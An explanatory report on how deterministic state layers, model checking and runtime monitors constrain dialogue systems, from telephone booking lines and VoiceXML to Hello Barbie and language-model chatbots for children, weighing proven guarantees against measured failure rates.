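# Finite-state dialogue control around language models in chatbots for children: what it guarantees and where it fails

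## State machines, language models and chatbots for children

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with a person in speech or writing. Many older ones were task-oriented systems, which did one defined job, such as selling a train ticket over the telephone. People wrote every sentence a caller could hear and fixed the order in which the sentences could come. Newer chatbots mostly rely on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to continue a passage and that writes new sentences during the conversation. Some developers of chatbots for children combine the two approaches. The language model writes the words, and a small program around it, called the state layer, controls what stage the conversation has reached and what may come next. The state layer is deterministic, which means that the same input in the same situation always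 has the same effect.

### One utterance on a booking line

Suppose a train company's phone system asks a caller, "Where do you want to travel to?" and the caller answers, "Um, York please." Four components handle the answer in turn.

Speech recognition converts the sound into text, usually with a score for how reliable the text is, because telephone lines are noisy and "York" sounds like "Cork". Language understanding then converts the text into something a program can use, such as *destination = York*. If the question had been "Where are you travelling from?", the same word would have meant the departure station, so this component needs a record of which question is still unanswered.

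The dialogue manager keeps that record and decides what the system does next. It might go straight on to the date of travel if the recognition score is high, but have the caller confirm the city first if the score is low. Confirming adds a turn but may prevent the caller from getting a ticket to Cork instead of York. The dialogue manager's output is a bare command, such as *confirm(destination = York)*.

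Language generation turns the command into a sentence. Older systems mostly did this by filling a blank in a sentence somebody had written, such as putting the city into "Did you say ___?" An authored line is a sentence that people wrote and approved before the conversation.

Recognition and understanding are guesses about what a person said and meant, and some are wrong. The last two steps in a system of this kind involve no guessing, so the same record leads to the same command, and the caller hears the same line.

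### The finite-state machine

The simplest dialogue manager is a finite-state machine. It has a finite set of states *S*, a starting state *s*₀ in *S*, a finite set of inputs *I*, and a function δ that gives the next state, δ(*s*, *i*), when the machine is in state *s* and receives input *i*. The next state depends only on the current state and the input, so two users who reach the same state by different routes get the same treatment from then on if they give the same inputs. To treat them differently, the designer has to make separate states for them.

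A tiny booking line needs three states: Ask, Confirm and Done. The machine starts in Ask, where the caller hears "Where do you want to travel to?" The inputs are *city*, *yes*, *no* and *unclear*. In Ask, a *city* leads to Confirm, and anything else leads back to Ask, so the caller hears the question again. In Confirm, the caller hears "Did you say York?" A *yes* leads to Done, a *no* leads back to Ask, and a new city or an unclear answer leaves the machine in Confirm. In Done, the caller hears that the ticket is on its way, and the machine stays there whatever the next input is.

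With three states and four inputs, the rule has twelve entries, which a person can read in a minute. The only entry that leads into Done from another state is *yes* in Confirm, so the machine never issues a ticket without a *yes*.

The machine's inputs are categories, but callers say things like "yeah" or "that's the one", or they just cough. A classifier is a model that assigns each utterance to a category, and it sometimes errs. If it classifies a mumbled "no" as *yes*, the machine moves to Done, as its rule prescribes, and the caller gets the wrong ticket.

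### How a language model writes a reply

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a model's vocabulary may hold 100,000 or more of them. In a chatbot, the text starts with an instruction on how the model should behave ("You are a friendly fox. Use short sentences. Talk only about the story."), followed by the conversation so far. To generate a reply, a program picks one token in line with the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The program repeats these steps until it picks a special token that marks the end of the reply.

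If *c* stands for the instruction plus the conversation so far, the probability of a whole reply with tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₙ is a product of these single steps:

P(*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ | *c*) = P(*w*₁ | *c*) × P(*w*₂ | *c*, *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *c*, *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁)

Suppose a child has told the fox about being scared of the wood, and the reply so far is "The wood is". The model might give "dark" a probability of 0.40, "quiet" 0.35 and "full" 0.10, with the rest spread over all other tokens. The program usually picks the next token at random in these proportions, so about four runs in ten continue with "dark". Each choice also changes the probabilities of all later tokens, so replies that begin with the same three words can go on to describe different things, such as an owl or a wolf.

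Developers can reduce the variety by lowering a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the random choice favours the most likely tokens. At zero, the program takes the most likely token each time. Even then, the text may vary a little on a commercial service, because computers that handle many requests together round their sums in slightly different ways, which can change the choice between two almost equally likely tokens. Identical output for identical input would be of limited help anyway, because children rarely give the same input twice.

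The instruction changes these same probabilities, making some continuations more likely and others less likely, but by itself it does not rule any out. With 100,000 tokens to choose from at each step, there are 10¹⁵⁰ possible sequences of thirty tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far more sensible ones than anyone could read in advance.

### Which chatbots, and which children

This report covers chatbots that developers make for children and that use a language model to hold a conversation. Some are built into toys, such as Gabbo, a soft toy from Curio Interactive. Others are tutors that talk a child through a science topic, apps that make up a story with the child, or programs that help a child put a feeling into words. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviews 35 studies in which children under 18 used such chatbots.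 Six were about children looking things up for themselves, five about writing stories with the chatbot, four about science and four about drawing out emotions. Most of the studies, 28 of the 35, used chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT models.

Lawmakers use a narrower term, "companion chatbot". According to CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026), a page on a California law of September 2026, the term covers chat programs that answer much as a person would, adjust to the user and can maintain a relationship from one conversation to the next. Until 2031, the law bans the sale of toys that contain one.

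Many children also use chatbots that were not designed for them. The most popular general chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Yet the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 36% of American 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds have used a chatbot or AI companion, based on a survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. A state layer in a children's app does not protect a child who uses a general chatbot instead.

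Figures for younger children come from parents and are rougher. One in three American children aged 8 and under use AI for learning, according to *Digital Childhood Starts at Age Two* (2025) by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families. AI toys reach the youngest children. In SSRS's *How parents view AI-enabled toys for young children*, nearly half of 1,004 American parents of children up to age 8 had bought an AI toy or considered buying one, a figure that doesn't separate owners from parents who only considered it. Nearly one in five parents wanted such a toy to act as a friend.

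### Why young children are a special case

The best-supported reason for special care is that children often treat these systems as friends. *Young Children's Perception and Interaction with Intelligent Agents* reviews 80 studies of children aged 3 to 8 and covers robots and voice assistants as well as chatbots. Children in these studies frequently credited such systems with thoughts and feelings, sometimes to the same degree as people or animals. Jayathilake and Ma found that children formed social ties with chatbots in 20 of their 35 studies, with friendships appearing from the preschool years to adolescence. In a project summarised in the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, researchers filmed 14 young children playing with the toy Gabbo. Children hugged it, kissed it and told it they loved it. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers,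 cautioned that this might be no more than vivid imagination, and children also love teddy bears that cannot talk.

Whether children treat a talking toy as a person seems to depend more on its talk than on its shape. In ten of the studies that Jayathilake and Ma reviewed, the chatbot took a non-human form, such as a tree, an emu or a lagoon, and children still responded to it as they would to a person. They conclude that fluent conversation may be enough on its own to produce this effect. If they are right, giving the chatbot a robot face would do little to prevent it, and designers have to make the chatbot safe through what it says.

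There is weaker evidence for another common claim, that young children seldom question what a chatbot tells them. Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, showed 37 children aged 6 to 10 a "SmartBot" that could write and make pictures, and then asked what they thought of it. Nearly all knew that it was not alive. About half thought it could think for itself, but only eight thought it always gave correct information. Few of the children seem to have trusted the bot completely, although the word "always" makes it easy to answer no, and a child who knows that the bot can be wrong may still believe the next thing it produces. The children came mostly from well-off families near one American university, and they watched the bot instead of talking to it.

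*How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants* discusses an older experiment that points to the same conclusion. About thirty children aged 5 and 6 could ask a voice assistant or a person about obscure animals. They asked the assistant more questions but showed no significant preference for its answers.

The problem may be less how much children trust chatbots than what they base that trust on. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), pupils designed their own chatbots. Elementary pupils considered a chatbot trustworthy if it was nice and helpful and did not hurt a friend. Children who understood that chatbots make things up still designed theirs to sound confident. A language model can easily produce a kind tone, but that tone is no evidence that its statements are true.

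The evidence gets thinner as the children get younger. Jayathilake and Ma found that the youngest group lacked awareness of the chatbot's limits and did not, for example, recognise its stock disclaimers. But that pattern rests on a couple of studies, and they also note that research on ages 2 to 6 is scarce, so the question may not have been studied properly. *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* covers seven studies of toys for children aged five and under, selected from 346 results in four databases, and found little or no evidence in them about effects on development or mental health. Çeri and Yılmaz (2026), in *Artificial intelligence interaction is not equivalent to social interaction*, warn that such systems can give a young child an illusion of social exchange, but acknowledge that much of their evidence comes from older children. Most claims about four-year-olds and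 talking language models are extrapolation. The effects of a bad sentence on a child that age are largely unknown, which seems a reason to ask for more certainty from the design.

### Guarantees and failure rates

Testers measure a chatbot's failure rate by holding many conversations with it and calculating the share of replies that are bad. When Common Sense Media (2026) assessed AI toys, for example, 27% of the outputs were inappropriate for children. A better product might score 0.1%, and the difference would matter a great deal to families, but both figures describe only the conversations that the testers held.

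A chatbot can pass every test and still sometimes give bad replies. By a standard rule of thumb, if testers see no bad reply in *n* independent trials, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. So 3,000 clean replies are compatible with one bad reply in 1,000. At that rate, a child who hears fifty replies a day would hear a bad one about every twenty days, and 10,000 such children would hear 500 a day in total. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, but adult testers do not mumble, change the subject or hand the toy to a sibling in quite the way that children do.

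A guarantee comes from a proof and covers every conversation the system can have, including those nobody tried, but it holds only under the proof's assumptions. If the program differs from the description used in the proof, the proof no longer protects the child, even though it is still true of the description.

Two guarantees matter for these chatbots. A guarantee about order is a proof that the conversation visits only permitted states, in permitted sequences. For example, a story app never begins the frightening chapter before a parent has approved it. A guarantee about wording is a proof that every sentence the child can hear is acceptable. If the app has forty lines, all written in advance, people can read every one, though they also have to consider what might fill any blanks, since a child could enter a rude word as the name in "Hello, ___!" When a language model writes the replies,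 there is no list to read, and the app can move through its states in the permitted order while the model writes something unacceptable in one of them.

This section covers what we can prove about a conversation between a child and a language model surrounded by a state layer, what remains only likely, and what researchers have seen when children used such systems.

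## Telephone dialogue systems: how the state machine was built and checked

By the late 1990s, a developer could build a simple telephone dialogue by drawing it as a graph. One program for this was the Rapid Application Developer, part of the CSLU toolkit for building spoken dialogue systems. The developer placed dialogue objects, most of them questions, on the screen and linked them with arrows, which determined every path a call could take. A node in the graph could also hold a smaller graph, so a developer could reuse a good way of asking for a surname in another system. *Modelling spoken dialogues with state transition diagrams* (McTear, 1998) reports on several projects that used the toolkit.

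One of the projects, at the University of Ulster, was a directory line that asked callers whom they wanted to reach. It first asked for the person's full name. If that failed, it asked for the surname alone, then its spelling, then the first name and, if necessary, the spelling of that too. It confirmed each success and gave up on a step after two attempts. Counting both sides, a smooth call took four turns, while the worst possible call took 30 and ended in failure. A developer can work out both figures from the graph before the system takes any calls.

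Early systems ran on each vendor's own equipment and were written in its own programming language. VoiceXML, a language for writing telephone dialogues as web pages, gave the industry a common format. W3C, which sets technical standards for the web, published version 1.0 (W3C, 2000) to bring web development methods to telephone systems, and version 2.0 in 2004. A VoiceXML page contains a form whose fields the caller fills in by answering questions. A program called a voice browser fetches the pages from a web server, plays the system's lines, runs the speech recogniser and sends the answers back. A W3C slide from 2004 describes a VoiceXML dialogue as "basically, a finite state automaton", which is another name for a finite-state machine.

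### A call to the bank

Turner (2004), in *Analysing Interactive Voice Services*, gives a sample script for a bank's telephone line. The caller first hears "What would you like to do?" and can answer "balance", "statement" or "close". Engineers call the list of accepted answers a grammar, and it can include variants such as "check my balance". When the voice is unfamiliar, it is much easier for the recogniser to pick the best match from this list than to find the right words among all the words of English.

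Suppose the caller says nothing for three seconds. The system explains the choices and repeats the question. The caller now says "My balance please", and the system asks "What is your account number?" The grammar for this question accepts only digits. The caller reads out six digits, but the bank has no account with that number, so the system asks the caller to try again.

On the second attempt, the recogniser finds a match but gives it a low score. *Where Do We Go from Here?* (Pieraccini and Huerta, 2008) describes a standard step in which the system repeats the recognised answer and asks the caller to confirm it with a yes or no. At the bank, the system would read the digits back. The grammar at this point contains only yes, no, a few synonyms and commands such as "help" and "operator", because callers are infuriated when the recogniser gets their correction wrong too. If the caller says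 no, the system asks for the account number again.

Turner's script also counts answers that match nothing. After the third, the caller hears an apology and a goodbye, and the call ends. A gentler design would transfer the caller to a person instead, which is the fallback Pieraccini and Huerta give as their example.

### VUI completeness

Designs like this rest on a principle that Pieraccini and Huerta call VUI completeness. The VUI, or voice user interface, is the part of the system that the caller hears and talks to. An application is VUI-complete if its designers have explicitly specified its behaviour for every situation that may arise in a call. "No unpredictable user input should ever lead to unforeseeable behaviour," Pieraccini and Huerta write. They accept only two outcomes: the caller completes the task as specified, or a fallback takes over.

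The definition lets designers handle whole classes of situations at once, so they don't have to foresee everything callers might say. Anything outside the grammar counts as *no match*, and silence counts as *no input*. Two extra arrows from each state therefore cover coughs, speech in another language, off-topic remarks and everything else the designers did not think of.

The specification is a graph of all the states, with tables that list the exact words the system speaks in each state, the answers the recogniser accepts, and the conditions for following each arrow. These conditions may depend on earlier answers or on the company's database. The designers hand the specification to programmers, who implement it as written. The client can also read and approve it.

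That signature was one reason the industry wanted completeness. Another was unreliable speech recognition. Pieraccini and Lubensky (2005) write in *Spoken Language Communication with Machines* that recognition of free-form speech was still highly error-prone in the mid-1990s, when two start-ups, SpeechWorks and Nuance, began selling systems that led callers through fixed questions. Callers mostly wanted to finish quickly and cared little whether they could talk as they would to a person. Companies wanted to save on staff, who accounted for over 70% of a typical call centre's running costs.

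Some experimental evidence supports the choice of fixed questions. McTear discusses a comparison of two versions of a call-assistance service, one that led callers through questions and one that let them ask for everything in a single sentence. The free version could finish in fewer turns, but it misrecognised callers' speech more often, and repairing the errors took extra turns. The version with fixed questions was no slower, and callers were satisfied with both. Those results depend on the recognisers of the 1990s, and with a good modern one the free version might well do better. The fixed questions were mainly a way to cope with poor speech recognition, with the useful side effect of making the dialogue easy to check.

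### What the graph costs

People usually complain that these systems are rigid. For example, a travel line might ask for the destination, origin, date and time, in that order, and a caller might answer the first question with "To London, on Friday". A simple graph has an arrow only for the destination at that point, so the system ignores the day and still asks for the date two questions later.

The designer can add arrows for callers who say more than the question requires, but there are many combinations. With four pieces of information, an answer can contain any of 15 combinations (2⁴ − 1), and each leaves a different set of questions to ask. Repairs and confirmations add more arrows at every node. McTear cites an estimate that a graph for a Philips travel system with about 1,000 questions would have needed tens of thousands of transitions, since almost any question could follow almost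 any other.

Even a fixed order of questions can be awkward if the answers depend on each other. In a Danish flight-booking system, a caller could choose a discounted fare, confirm several other details and only then learn that there was no discount at the desired time. The caller then had to say "change" repeatedly, undoing one answer at a time, to reach the one they wanted to change.

Frame-based systems avoid most of these arrows. A frame is a form with empty fields, and the dialogue manager has a short list of rules for requesting missing information, such as the origin or destination. Callers can fill in the fields in any order and several at once, and four rules are enough to handle all 15 subsets of four fields. VoiceXML's built-in Form Interpretation Algorithm works this way.

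The drawback is that the graph no longer shows the whole state of the conversation, because part of it is in memory. If a line serves 500 cities, the origin and destination fields alone allow 501 × 501 combinations, about 250,000, since each field can also be empty. Pieraccini and Huerta point out that a controller with arbitrary memory is not really a finite-state model, even if its drawing has only a few nodes and arrows. A client can read the drawing in a few minutes, but a program that checks every possible situation has to cover far more than the drawing shows.

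Research systems went beyond fixed graphs. In the information-state approach, the dialogue manager keeps a structured record of what the two sides have established and what they still want, and rules update the record and choose the next step. Other systems work from a description of goals. One that Pieraccini and Huerta describe keeps an agenda of things to find out and rebuilds it during the call, because nobody knows at the start how many flights the caller's journey will involve. Such designs can handle negotiation, which a fixed graph handles badly. But they needed expensive specialists, and clients had no complete graph to sign off on.

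One compromise that did sell was to ask callers an open question, such as "How may I help you?", and have a classifier assign each answer to one of a fixed number of categories, such as billing or repairs. From then on, the call follows an ordinary graph. Callers can answer in their own words, and the designers still know every state and every line in the system. The only uncertainty is which category the classifier will choose.

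### Checking a small graph

Here is a reduced version of the bank line. It has five states and starts in Choose.

| State | What the caller hears | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Choose | "What would you like to do?" | *balance* leads to Number, *operator* to Person, anything else back to Choose |
| Number | "What is your account number?" | *digits* lead to Confirm, *operator* to Person, anything else back to Number |
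| Confirm | "Did you say 435671?" | *yes* leads to Balance, *no* to Number, *operator* to Person, anything else back to Confirm |
| Balance | "Your balance is 751 dollars." | the call ends |
| Person | "I am putting you through." | the call ends |

The most basic check is reachability, which finds the states a call can get to. A program starts with the set {Choose}, adds every state that an arrow leads to from a state in the set, and repeats this until there are no new states to add. The first round adds Number and Person, the second adds Confirm and the third adds Balance. The procedure always finishes because the number of states is finite. If the designer had written a sixth state, Statement, and forgotten to draw an arrow to it, Statement would not be in the set, and no caller could hear its line.

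The same procedure can prove that something never happens. If we delete the *yes* arrow from Confirm and compute the set again, Balance is missing. Every route to Balance therefore uses that arrow, so no caller hears a balance before a *yes*.

A deadlock is a state where the call cannot continue but was not meant to end. Suppose the designer draws an arrow from Choose to Statement, where the caller hears "Which month?", but no arrow out of Statement. The caller names a month and then hears nothing more. A program finds such mistakes by listing the reachable states that have no way out and comparing them with the intended ends, here Balance and Person.

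Other properties are about whole paths, and engineers write them in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. In one common version, EF *p* means that some path leads to a state where *p* is true, AF *p* means that every path does, and AG *p* means that *p* is true at every point of every path. Two properties of the bank line look similar:

AG EF (Balance or Person)

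AF (Balance or Person)

The first formula means that, whatever has happened so far, the caller can still reach a balance or a person, and it is true of the table. The second means that every caller eventually reaches one, and it is false, because a caller who mumbles at Choose stays in Choose and could mumble forever. A model checker is a program that explores the reachable states and tests a formula on them. If the formula fails, the checker can give a path on which it fails, so the designer can see what went wrong.

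The bank line can be repaired by making the machine count failures. Every *no* and every unusable answer counts as a failure, and the third failure leads to Person. The machine needs separate copies of Choose, Number and Confirm for zero, one and two failures, so it has eleven states instead of five. With this change, the second formula becomes true, and no call needs more than seven answers from the caller.

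The count has more than doubled the number of states, and everything else the machine remembers also multiplies it. If the machine counts without an upper limit, or stores whatever words the caller used, the set of states to explore is no longer finite.

### Call flows in LOTOS

Turner ran into this problem with VoiceXML. Developers could easily write scripts with hidden loops, and they could not prove anything about a script because the language had no formal definition. The standard also left some behavior undefined, such as which of two pieces of a script would run if both applied to the same event.

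Turner developed CRESS, a notation for drawing call flows. The CRESS tools translate a drawing into VoiceXML, which runs the telephone service, and into LOTOS, a formal language for describing processes that exchange messages. Analysis tools can check the LOTOS version, but callers hear the VoiceXML version, so the results apply to the service only as far as the two translations match.

Turner did not attempt full verification because the LOTOS version usually has infinitely many states, and standard model checkers cannot explore them all. The states are unlimited because messages contain text of any length, such as the caller's words, and because the dialogue can repeat indefinitely.

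Instead, Turner added observer processes, small programs that run alongside the call flow and monitor its messages. In LOTOS, processes can be linked so that a message goes through only if all of them accept it. An observer can therefore accept every message until a rule is broken and then refuse the next one, which halts the whole description. The tool searches for these halts, and the messages leading up to each one show how the rule was broken.

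The test case was a phone line for charity donations that asked callers "Which charity?" and let them choose UNICEF, the WWF or the Red Cross. The observer counted how many times in a row the question was asked and did not allow a fourth. A tool explored the possible calls to a depth of 15 steps and found several that ended in a halt. In one, the caller pressed a wrong key, triggered an invalid event and then named a charity that was not on the list, and the line repeated the question each time. The diagram set no limit on these repeats, so the design had to change.

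A search of this kind is good at finding mistakes but cannot rule them out, since a mistake at step 16 would have gone unnoticed. The same is true of the test scenarios that Turner wrote in a companion language, MUSTARD. Some specify what must not happen. In one, the caller chooses the Red Cross and an amount but declines to confirm, and the test fails if the donation still goes to the server.

Seven years later, Turner, Gillespie and McMichael (2011) did achieve full verification in *Rigorous Development of Prompting Dialogues*. Their four dialogues guide people with dementia, brain injuries or similar conditions through testing blood sugar, washing hands, putting on an artificial leg and making a strawberry smoothie. The model checker could handle about 4.3 billion states or transitions, and at first even the hand-washing dialogue exceeded that limit.

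They made the descriptions smaller by allowing only yes and no as spoken answers, keeping only the latest answer in memory, and no longer counting how often a question had come up. None of the four dialogues used the older answers or the count, so users would not have noticed any difference. Dropping the count alone reduced the artificial-leg dialogue from 561,770 states to 753.

The properties that Turner and colleagues checked contain the exact authored lines. For example, the tool confirmed that every run of the artificial-leg dialogue leads either to "Well done! You have now put your leg on safely" or to "Ask a person if you need some help". But the dialogue has loops, and a user who kept giving the same answers could stay in one forever, so the tool presumably disregards endless repetition. In practice, the designers expected people to give up after hearing the same question several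 times, and every dialogue has a way out that sends them to a helper.

The checks found some mistakes across the four dialogues, even though the artificial-leg dialogue had already been through 17 rounds of revision and a clinical trial. A few arrows in the smoothie dialogue led to the wrong place, and elsewhere a passage did not repeat properly because the diagram cleared the wrong answers. The wording also varied slightly, with "Can you put the liner on?" in one place and "Can you put on the liner?" in another, which might confuse somebody who is already struggling. The mistakes were minor, but a person who ends up at the wrong step while putting on an artificial leg could fall.

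### Replayed calls and random input

A proof about a design does not show that the running system follows it. Engineers at AT&T compared the two by replaying real calls. *System and Method for the Automatic Validation of Dialog Run Time Systems* (Castillo, Roycraft and Wilson, 2014), a patent application that goes back to a 2004 filing, describes the method. A program converts the drawn call flow into rules for permitted sequences and then into a finite-state machine. Each call leaves a record of the lines the system played, the caller's responses and how the system interpreted them. A second program feeds the sequence from this record into the machine. Acceptance means that the call followed the design, and rejection means that something in the running system is wrong.

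In one example, a caller to a mail-order company gives an item number, confirms it, gives a credit card number and says how many items to send. If the record of a call shows the credit card question before the confirmation, the machine rejects the record. A program can also generate test calls by following the machine's arrows, because every route from the start to an end is a possible call. Castillo and colleagues note that a call flow can contain tens of thousands of dialogues or even an unlimited number, far more than a developer could find by looking at the drawing.

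The state machine is only as accurate as the drawing it is built from, as an example in the patent application inadvertently shows. The system is supposed to tell callers that they have ordered too many items only after they exceed a limit. The test for this limit lacked a branch, so the conversion program printed an error message, and the rules it produced allow the refusal after any order. A log in which the system refused a customer's first item would therefore pass the check. The patent application doesn't report how many faults the method found in real calls.

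Replaying calls can only reveal problems that some caller has already had. *Some Notes on the Complexity of Dialogues* (Alexandersson and Heisterkamp, 2000) describes VALDIA, a program that tested a dialogue manager before there were any callers. VALDIA bypassed speech recognition, fed the dialogue manager random combinations of meanings and checked for crashes, endless repetition and silence. The system being tested was meant to answer questions about car insurance and sell policies. It let callers say anything at any time and was not a finite-state design.

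They also calculated how long it would take to test every possible utterance. The dialogue manager could handle 25 kinds of meaning, such as a greeting or a type of car, and they allowed up to nine in one utterance, which by their count made 1.9 billion possible utterances. Testing each one on its own, at ten a second, would have taken more than six years. There are about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ possible sequences of two utterances.

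Random input still found faults quickly. If a caller said goodbye and asked for a repetition in the same utterance, the dialogue manager pursued two conflicting goals and hung. The phrase "older or younger than 5 years" also caused problems. In some runs, a memory error crashed the program after about 500 dialogues. Testers would not have noticed this error in ordinary testing with people, but it would have appeared soon after delivery.

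If 10,000 random dialogues ran without a fault, the rule of thumb from the introduction would put the failure rate for random input below about 0.03%. Real callers do not talk at random, so they may well produce the one failing combination more often than VALDIA did. Alexandersson and Heisterkamp considered finite-state systems comparatively simple to test, because such a system recognises only the utterances it was designed for, and a program can list its dialogues one by one.

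### Monitors for chatbots

More recent work checks conversations as they happen. *RV4Chatbot* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2024) connects a chatbot to a monitor, a separate program that receives one event at a time and checks whether the conversation still satisfies a given property. The monitor returns true, false or inconclusive. If the result is false, the user gets a message explaining the problem, and the chatbot goes back to waiting for input.

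The monitor observes two kinds of events, the user's intents and the chatbot's actions, along with any details such as a position or a name. An intent is the category that a classifier has assigned to the user's message. Gatti and colleagues state that they check whether the messages of a conversation fit together, not how the chatbot produces each one.

Gatti and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for planning a factory floor. If a user asks for a robot at position (3, 5), the request is acceptable only if nothing is there yet, so the monitor has to store earlier requests. A graph that stored the same information would need a separate state for every possible arrangement of the floor. The monitor avoids this because it follows only the conversation taking place, but for the same reason it cannot prove anything about conversations that have not happened. They suggest combining monitors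 with model checking at the design stage, which other researchers have tried on a hotel-booking chatbot.

The monitor has two versions, for the chatbot frameworks Rasa and Dialogflow. In a test conversation of twelve messages, it added hardly any delay. But the Rasa version can only react after the chatbot has carried out a wrong action, so if the action was to send a message, the user has already read it. Its developers accepted this because the Rasa version was much simpler to add to an existing chatbot.

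Both versions are for chatbots whose answers a developer has written. Gatti and colleagues leave generative chatbots to future work, partly because they may not produce intents for a monitor to observe.

### Recognition errors and authored lines

None of these proofs covers speech recognition. A "no" misheard as "yes" can still lead to Balance, just as it led to the wrong ticket in the introduction. AT&T's replay can miss the same error because the machine works with the system's interpretation of the answer, and *yes* is legal at that point.

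Such errors were common. Alexandersson and Heisterkamp report that their recogniser got every fourth or fifth word wrong with some speakers. Turner and colleagues report 99% accuracy for an earlier version of their spoken guides under good conditions, with a small vocabulary, noise filters and only one person in the room. If that accuracy applies to each answer independently, a dialogue with 50 answers still has about a 40% chance of at least one error.

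Confirmation greatly reduces errors, because a wrong answer gets through only if the recogniser mishears both the answer and the "no" that should correct it. At 1% each, that would be one answer in 10,000 if the errors were independent, but a bad line or an unusual accent makes both more likely at once. Among other properties, Gatti and colleagues monitor whether the classifier's confidence in each message is above 60%. This stops some doubtful messages, but a classifier can also be confident and wrong. These measures lower the error rate but don't guarantee any limit on it.

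The older systems had much more control over their output, because people had written the lines. Each state had a particular sentence, so proving the order of the states also proved the order of the sentences. A client could read every sentence before signing. In Turner's donation line, the caller hears "You donated $50 to WWF", and the grammar allows only a sum of money and one of three charities in the two blanks. Some children's products have used prewritten lines in the same way.

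Even with the proof, technical faults could still affect what the caller heard. Turner and colleagues found that their old version of the speech software sometimes failed to play a line that the script required. But a fault like that causes silence and cannot produce an unapproved sentence.

In the factory example, the event that signals a successful addition to the monitor contains only the name of the chatbot's last action, *utter_add_object*. The name is enough because a developer wrote the sentence that goes with it, and anyone can look that sentence up. If a language model wrote the sentence, the monitor would receive the same name whatever the user read.

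## Scripted chatbots, including those for children

Some developers have applied the telephone method to conversations without a task, about friends, pets, school or feelings. People still write the lines, and a program chooses among them. A bank's customer wants one of a few things and the designers know when the call has succeeded, but a seven-year-old talking to a doll may bring up anything, and no final state marks success.

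### Hello Barbie's 8,000 lines

The first talking Barbie, released in 1968, had a pull string that played one of eight phrases, regardless of what the child had said. Hello Barbie, which Mattel released in 2015, had about 8,000 lines and chose among them based on what the child said. *Barbie Wants to Get to Know Your Child* (Vlahos, 2015) followed its development.

The child held down a button on the doll's belt and spoke into a microphone in its necklace. The sound went over Wi-Fi to servers run by ToyTalk, the San Francisco company that built the conversation for Mattel. Speech recognition turned the sound into text, and a program used keywords in the text to choose which recording the doll played. This took less than a second.

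After the line "Hey, how are you?", for example, the program checked the child's answer for dozens of words. "Good", "fine" or "not bad" led to "Great! Me, too", and "bad" led to "I'm sorry to hear that". For a question about music, the program had replies to nearly 200 answers. If nothing matched, the child heard a fallback such as "Really? No way!", which suits almost any remark.

The fallback served the same purpose as the *no match* arrow on a telephone line, but it hid the failure, and there was no operator to take over.

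The writers could also flag important answers for use days or weeks later. Sarah Wulfeck, one of the writers, wanted the doll to remember that a child had two mothers, or to avoid mentioning a grandmother who had died. As on the telephone lines, storing these answers multiplies the situations to check but adds no new sentences.

ToyTalk's co-founder Oren Jacob said in CBS News' *56 Years After Creation, Barbie Finally Finds Her Voice* that the two companies' writers wrote everything the doll would say. In *An exploratory research about ethical issues on a smart toy*, Albuquerque, Fantinato and colleagues likewise describe a fixed set of 8,000 handmade phrases, with none taken from the open web. They also report that ToyTalk used sequence-to-sequence models, neural networks that turn one string of words or sounds into another. This is hard to reconcile with the keyword lists Vlahos saw, unless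 the paper is referring to speech recognition. Either way, the doll could only play recordings of lines written by people.

Three writers, later joined by a fourth, had written none of these lines in February 2015, about 3,000 by May and 7,000 by August. Mattel's staff reviewed them in batches. Everyone at the June meeting that Vlahos attended remembered Teen Talk Barbie, a 1992 doll that said "Math class is tough". Mattel had been forced to apologise for the line.

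The reviewers checked the doll's lines closely. A marketing manager objected to greeting a girl with "You're beautiful" because the first compliment should not be about looks. A colleague thought "a lover of the literary", the doll's praise for a keen reader, sounded slightly improper. A lawyer feared an award for cleaning up bugs might encourage children to squash them. The reviewers also rejected the word "cockroach" because someone could edit the recording to make the doll swear.

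Outsiders could read the script too. TechRepublic's *Wi-Fi-enabled 'Hello Barbie' records conversations with kids* pointed readers to more than 260 pages of dialogue when the doll went on sale. At ten seconds a line, one person could read all 8,000 lines in about 22 hours. Because an actress had recorded every line, none had a blank that could be filled with a child's rude word.

This comes close to a guarantee about wording, provided that the reviewers judged well and nobody else could send sound to the doll. But it covers each line only on its own, and whether a line is acceptable also depends on what the child has just said. Two people can read 8,000 lines in a working week and discuss the doubtful ones, but they cannot check each line against every remark a child might make, because there is no list of those remarks.

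### Approved lines at the wrong moment

On many topics, a mismatched reply matters little. Albuquerque and colleagues reproduce nine replies about hairstyles, from ponytails to dreadlocks, and all nine are compliments. If the program mistook braids for a ponytail, it would still compliment the child, but for the wrong hairstyle.

Wulfeck expected girls to take the doll into their bedrooms, close the door and ask it things they would not ask an adult. The writers prepared responses for some of these moments. If a child asked whether Barbie believed in God, the doll would say that beliefs are very personal. If a child asked whether she was pretty, it would tell her that she was, and that she was also "smart, talented and funny". It would tell a child who reported being bullied that this was "something you should talk to a grown-up about". ToyTalk had the doll ignore insults because it thought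 reacting would encourage more of them.

According to Albuquerque and colleagues, Barbie responded to questions containing words such as "blood", "death" or "violence" by asking a question on a different subject. This is sensible when a child is trying to make Barbie say something gruesome, but a cheerful new question could hurt a child whose grandfather has just died. Both children might use the word "death", so the word alone is not enough to distinguish them.

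In August 2015, Mattel tried the unfinished doll on seven girls aged 6 to 8. The doll asked one of them, Tiara, to name something nice her sister did for her. Tiara said her sister did nothing nice. The doll then asked for the last nice thing her sister had done, and Tiara said she had helped with a project and then destroyed it. The doll responded, "Oh, yeah, tell me more!" Tiara tried to drop the subject, and the doll asked whether she had told her sister lately how cool she was.

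No reviewer would have removed any of those lines, which would suit a girl who had just praised her sister. The program seems to have detected that Tiara was talking about her sister, but not that Tiara was upset.

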